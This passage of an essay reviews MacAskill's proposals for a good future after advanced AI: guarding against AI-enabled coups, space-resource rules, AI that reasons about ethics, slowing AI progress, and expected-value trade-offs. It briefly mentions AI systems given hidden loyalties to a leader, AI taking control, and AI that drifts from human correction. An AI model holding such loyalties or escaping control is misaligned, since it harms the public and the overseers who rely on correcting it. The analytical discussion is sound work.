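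The second measure is to prevent autocracy after advanced AI, because a ruler who no longer needs human soldiers or workers might never lose power. MacAskill draws on *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which describes three dangers: developers could make AI systems loyal to one leader, give them undetectable loyalties, or give a small group sole access to systems that can plan a coup. The proposed defences include AI systems that obey the law and refuse to help with coups, several suppliers of military AI, and security strict enough to limit what even a company's executives can do. MacAskill also wants to keep any single country from dominating. In an 80,000 Hours interview (Wiblin 2026), he said that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but that a whole coalition of them is unlikely to. If each of five democracies had an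 independent 20% chance, all five would become authoritarian only about once in 3,000 cases. The chances are probably not independent, since the same technology would tempt every government.

The third measure is a set of rules for claiming resources in space. Without them, MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that whoever grabs resources first will keep them. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company with a brief lead could use that energy to outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. Later, first claims could also settle who owns nearly everything outside the solar system. One possible rule would forbid any country or company to harness most of the Sun's output or claim most of the accessible stars and galaxies this century. Another, suggested by Ord, would require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system,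 unless its purpose is scientific. Rules could also take effect only when needed, for example once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. By contrast, a 2015 American law gives citizens and companies the right to own and sell what they extract from asteroids and the Moon.

The fourth measure is to train AI systems to care about doing good, be unsure what that is, and reason well about it. Much safety work tries to make AI systems accept human correction (corrigibility) or make them unable to do harm even if they try (control), and MacAskill wants these traits also. They are meant to keep powerful people from getting advice that only serves their narrow interests, and to keep AI systems from taking control and filling space with something worthless.

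He gives a reason for training systems to reason about ethics instead of giving them a finished morality. A system with a slightly wrong moral view will probably try to preserve it, but a system with a slightly wrong method of moral reasoning might notice the error and correct it. Good enough methods should therefore be a broader target than good enough values. This depends on the method being able to detect its errors. Carlsmith's imagined galaxy-sized self suggests that a method can also lead someone steadily away from everything they care about.

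MacAskill thinks companies are unlikely to build such systems, because they want models that give predictable answers and avoid controversy. The proposal also conflicts with safety, since a system that changes its aims when it finds better reasons may be harder to control. In his interview with Wiblin, MacAskill favoured something between an AI that does whatever its user wants and one that pursues goals wholly its own. This AI would have broad, uncontroversial concerns for other people but would not promote a particular moral view. Even so, a few people at a few companies would choose the character of an adviser to millions, and any slant they gave it would push its users' opinions in the same direction.

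### Buying time

All four measures take time, so MacAskill would also like to slow the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. If the United States slows down, China may not, but MacAskill thinks this problem is less severe than it looks because spying would soon reveal cheating and each country could respond to what the other did. He adds that a leading country could promise to share power and benefits, since 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. That is true for governments whose wants are easy to satisfy, but a government that wanted as many galaxies as possible would value the two equally.

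Participants in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* disagreed about when to pause AI development. One wanted a pause as soon as possible, so that people could work out how to make AI systems good at philosophy before building more capable ones. Another replied that a pause might be ten times as useful once AI systems could help with such questions, so an international pause in two years would be better than one now. The argument for waiting depends on how likely it is that governments will still be able to agree on a pause by then. If that chance were below one in ten, even a tenfold advantage would not justify the delay.

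### What a society has to fix in order to stay open

Someone has to protect openness, and MacAskill's list requires arrangements that nobody can easily overturn. He compares viatopia to the American Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process that allowed experiments and left the outcomes open. A viatopia is therefore a partial lock-in, and any errors that its fixed process cannot correct would last.

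How firmly to fix present values and institutions depends partly on whether change is likely to improve them. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill said that, before looking at the evidence, people should assume their values are about as good as one would expect on average. But he thinks the world is more democratic than it would probably be if history ran again. Together these views suggest protecting democratic institutions more firmly than present moral opinions. They also explain why he worries about wars and pandemics that would kill billions without ending humanity, since the survivors might be less democratic and less open-minded.

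Stability can cost more than it is worth. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi imagine that terrorists could soon kill everyone with engineered diseases. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also reduce diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted. To measure the effect of any action, they add two parts:

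change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀),

where P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, K is the value of the future if people avoid one, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the world without and with the action. Setting K₀ at 1, the world government gains 0.01 from greater safety and loses 0.05 from a worse future, so it leaves the world worse off by 0.04. It would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5%.

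The same example shows why openness can't be an absolute rule. If the risk were 20%, a society that refused such a government to keep its options open would probably lose more options than it kept.

### Whether reflection is neutral

MacAskill's proposals favour people who want to reflect. A believer who thinks doubt is a sin loses something when society encourages everyone to question their values, even if nobody forbids the religion. Moorhouse described a similar division among people who think about life after AGI. Some believe great futures must be recognisably human, and others believe they will be radically different and perhaps not run by humans. The first group already loses if society adopts a process that might give other kinds of minds control of the future.

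In reply to MacAskill, the AI researcher Wei Dai argued that helping better arguments to win requires some agreement about which arguments are better, and that people disagree strongly about this. He also thinks that most people lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well, and that much moral talk is a competition for status that nobody wants to admit to. He concluded that a viatopia might need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that is convincing enough for everyone to accept. It may not need that much agreement, since courts and scientific journals work tolerably well without it, though courts can check many of their judgements against facts, which is seldom possible with a theory of population ethics.

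Another commenter, Simon, hoped that nobody would need to decide which values are best if society relied on markets, with governments preventing monopoly and taxing harm to others. Ord objected that economic theory shows only that markets, under ideal conditions, reach a point where nobody can gain without someone else losing. That point need not maximise welfare, since a world with one contented person and eight billion miserable ones can qualify. Simon agreed that the plan would need redistribution. Even then, markets would do nothing for digital minds that people own and that have no money.

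### When a temporary rule runs out

Someone has to make sure that a temporary rule actually expires. If the rule gave an institution power, that institution may control the vote on renewal, or the AI systems that are supposed to shut it down. Forethought concedes in a footnote that rivals might spend huge amounts to gain influence before each renewal. Jefferson's argument also assumes that generations replace one another. If people stopped dying, the living would have written the old laws themselves. MacAskill suspects that we should then treat a person's future self as somebody else over long enough periods.

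Expiry is safer for some rules than for others. When a grant of emergency power lapses, power becomes less concentrated again. But once a ban on claiming other stars lapses, anyone can claim them, and a country could spend the whole ban preparing to launch on the day it ended. A ban renewed every 20 years, with a 90% chance of success each time, would have only a 59% chance of getting through its first five renewals. So restraints on irreversible acts should probably stay in force until people agree to lift them, while powers should end unless people agree to extend them. The restraints would still need to be enforced. Moorhouse has written that he doesn't expect binding space treaties to hold, and that the case for working on space governance does not mainly depend on them.

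### Aiming for the best or improving step by step

The reader who wanted to improve the ship and stop steering for the island accepted that the best futures are rare, but he objected that a plan aimed at a tiny target might bring few benefits along the way if it failed.

Moorhouse agreed that the island was a misleading image. A voyage can go well or badly whether or not the ship arrives, futures may not divide neatly into successes and failures, and the value of a society may depend partly on how it got there. He then separated two worries. The first is that the plan most likely to produce a great future may be a bad plan overall. Suppose that giving one person total power has a 5% chance of producing the best feasible future and otherwise produces nothing of value, while gradual reform reliably produces a future worth 8% as much as the best one. Reform has no chance of reaching the target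 but has the higher expected value. Moorhouse found this worry plausible and said nobody should simply maximise the chance of a great future. He treats "make great futures more likely" as a rule of thumb for finding the actions with the highest expected value.

The second worry remains when the long shot has the higher expected value. If total power had a 20% chance of success, its expected value would be 0.2, while reform's would still be 0.08. Moorhouse sympathised with this worry too, and replied that the series doesn't claim that the most valuable plan is always the right one. So a reader can refuse the gamble on moral grounds, but can't say that reform has the higher expected value without rejecting the figures or the scale.

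*Beyond Existential Risk* disputes Bostrom's "Maxipok", a rule of thumb that tells people who want to do good impartially to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi argue that the rule works only if nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value. They think futures will vary much more smoothly, partly because groups with different values may divide up space. If so, giving people with better values a slightly larger share would make the future slightly better, whether or not it ever becomes mostly great. This brings MacAskill close to the reader's position, since both see value in improvements that fall short of the target.

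Moorhouse hopes that the two approaches will recommend much the same actions, and notes that concentrated power looks bad under both. The reader replied by recommending *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, in which the philosopher Gerald Gaus discusses cases where the nearest improvement lies in the opposite direction from the best outcome. MacAskill's question about whether to speed up AI could be such a case. Suppose that rushing ahead would cure diseases sooner but lead to a future worth 0.05, because the first companies to reach space would keep control of it. Going slowly would leave people ill for longer but give a 15% chance of a future worth 0.6, and otherwise one worth 0.02. The slow path has an expected value of about 0.11, more than twice as much, but someone who always takes the next clear improvement would rush ahead.

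The reader also wanted the good regions to be resilient. But a society that resists every disturbance may also resist improvement, so even someone who improves it one step at a time has to ask which steps are irreversible.
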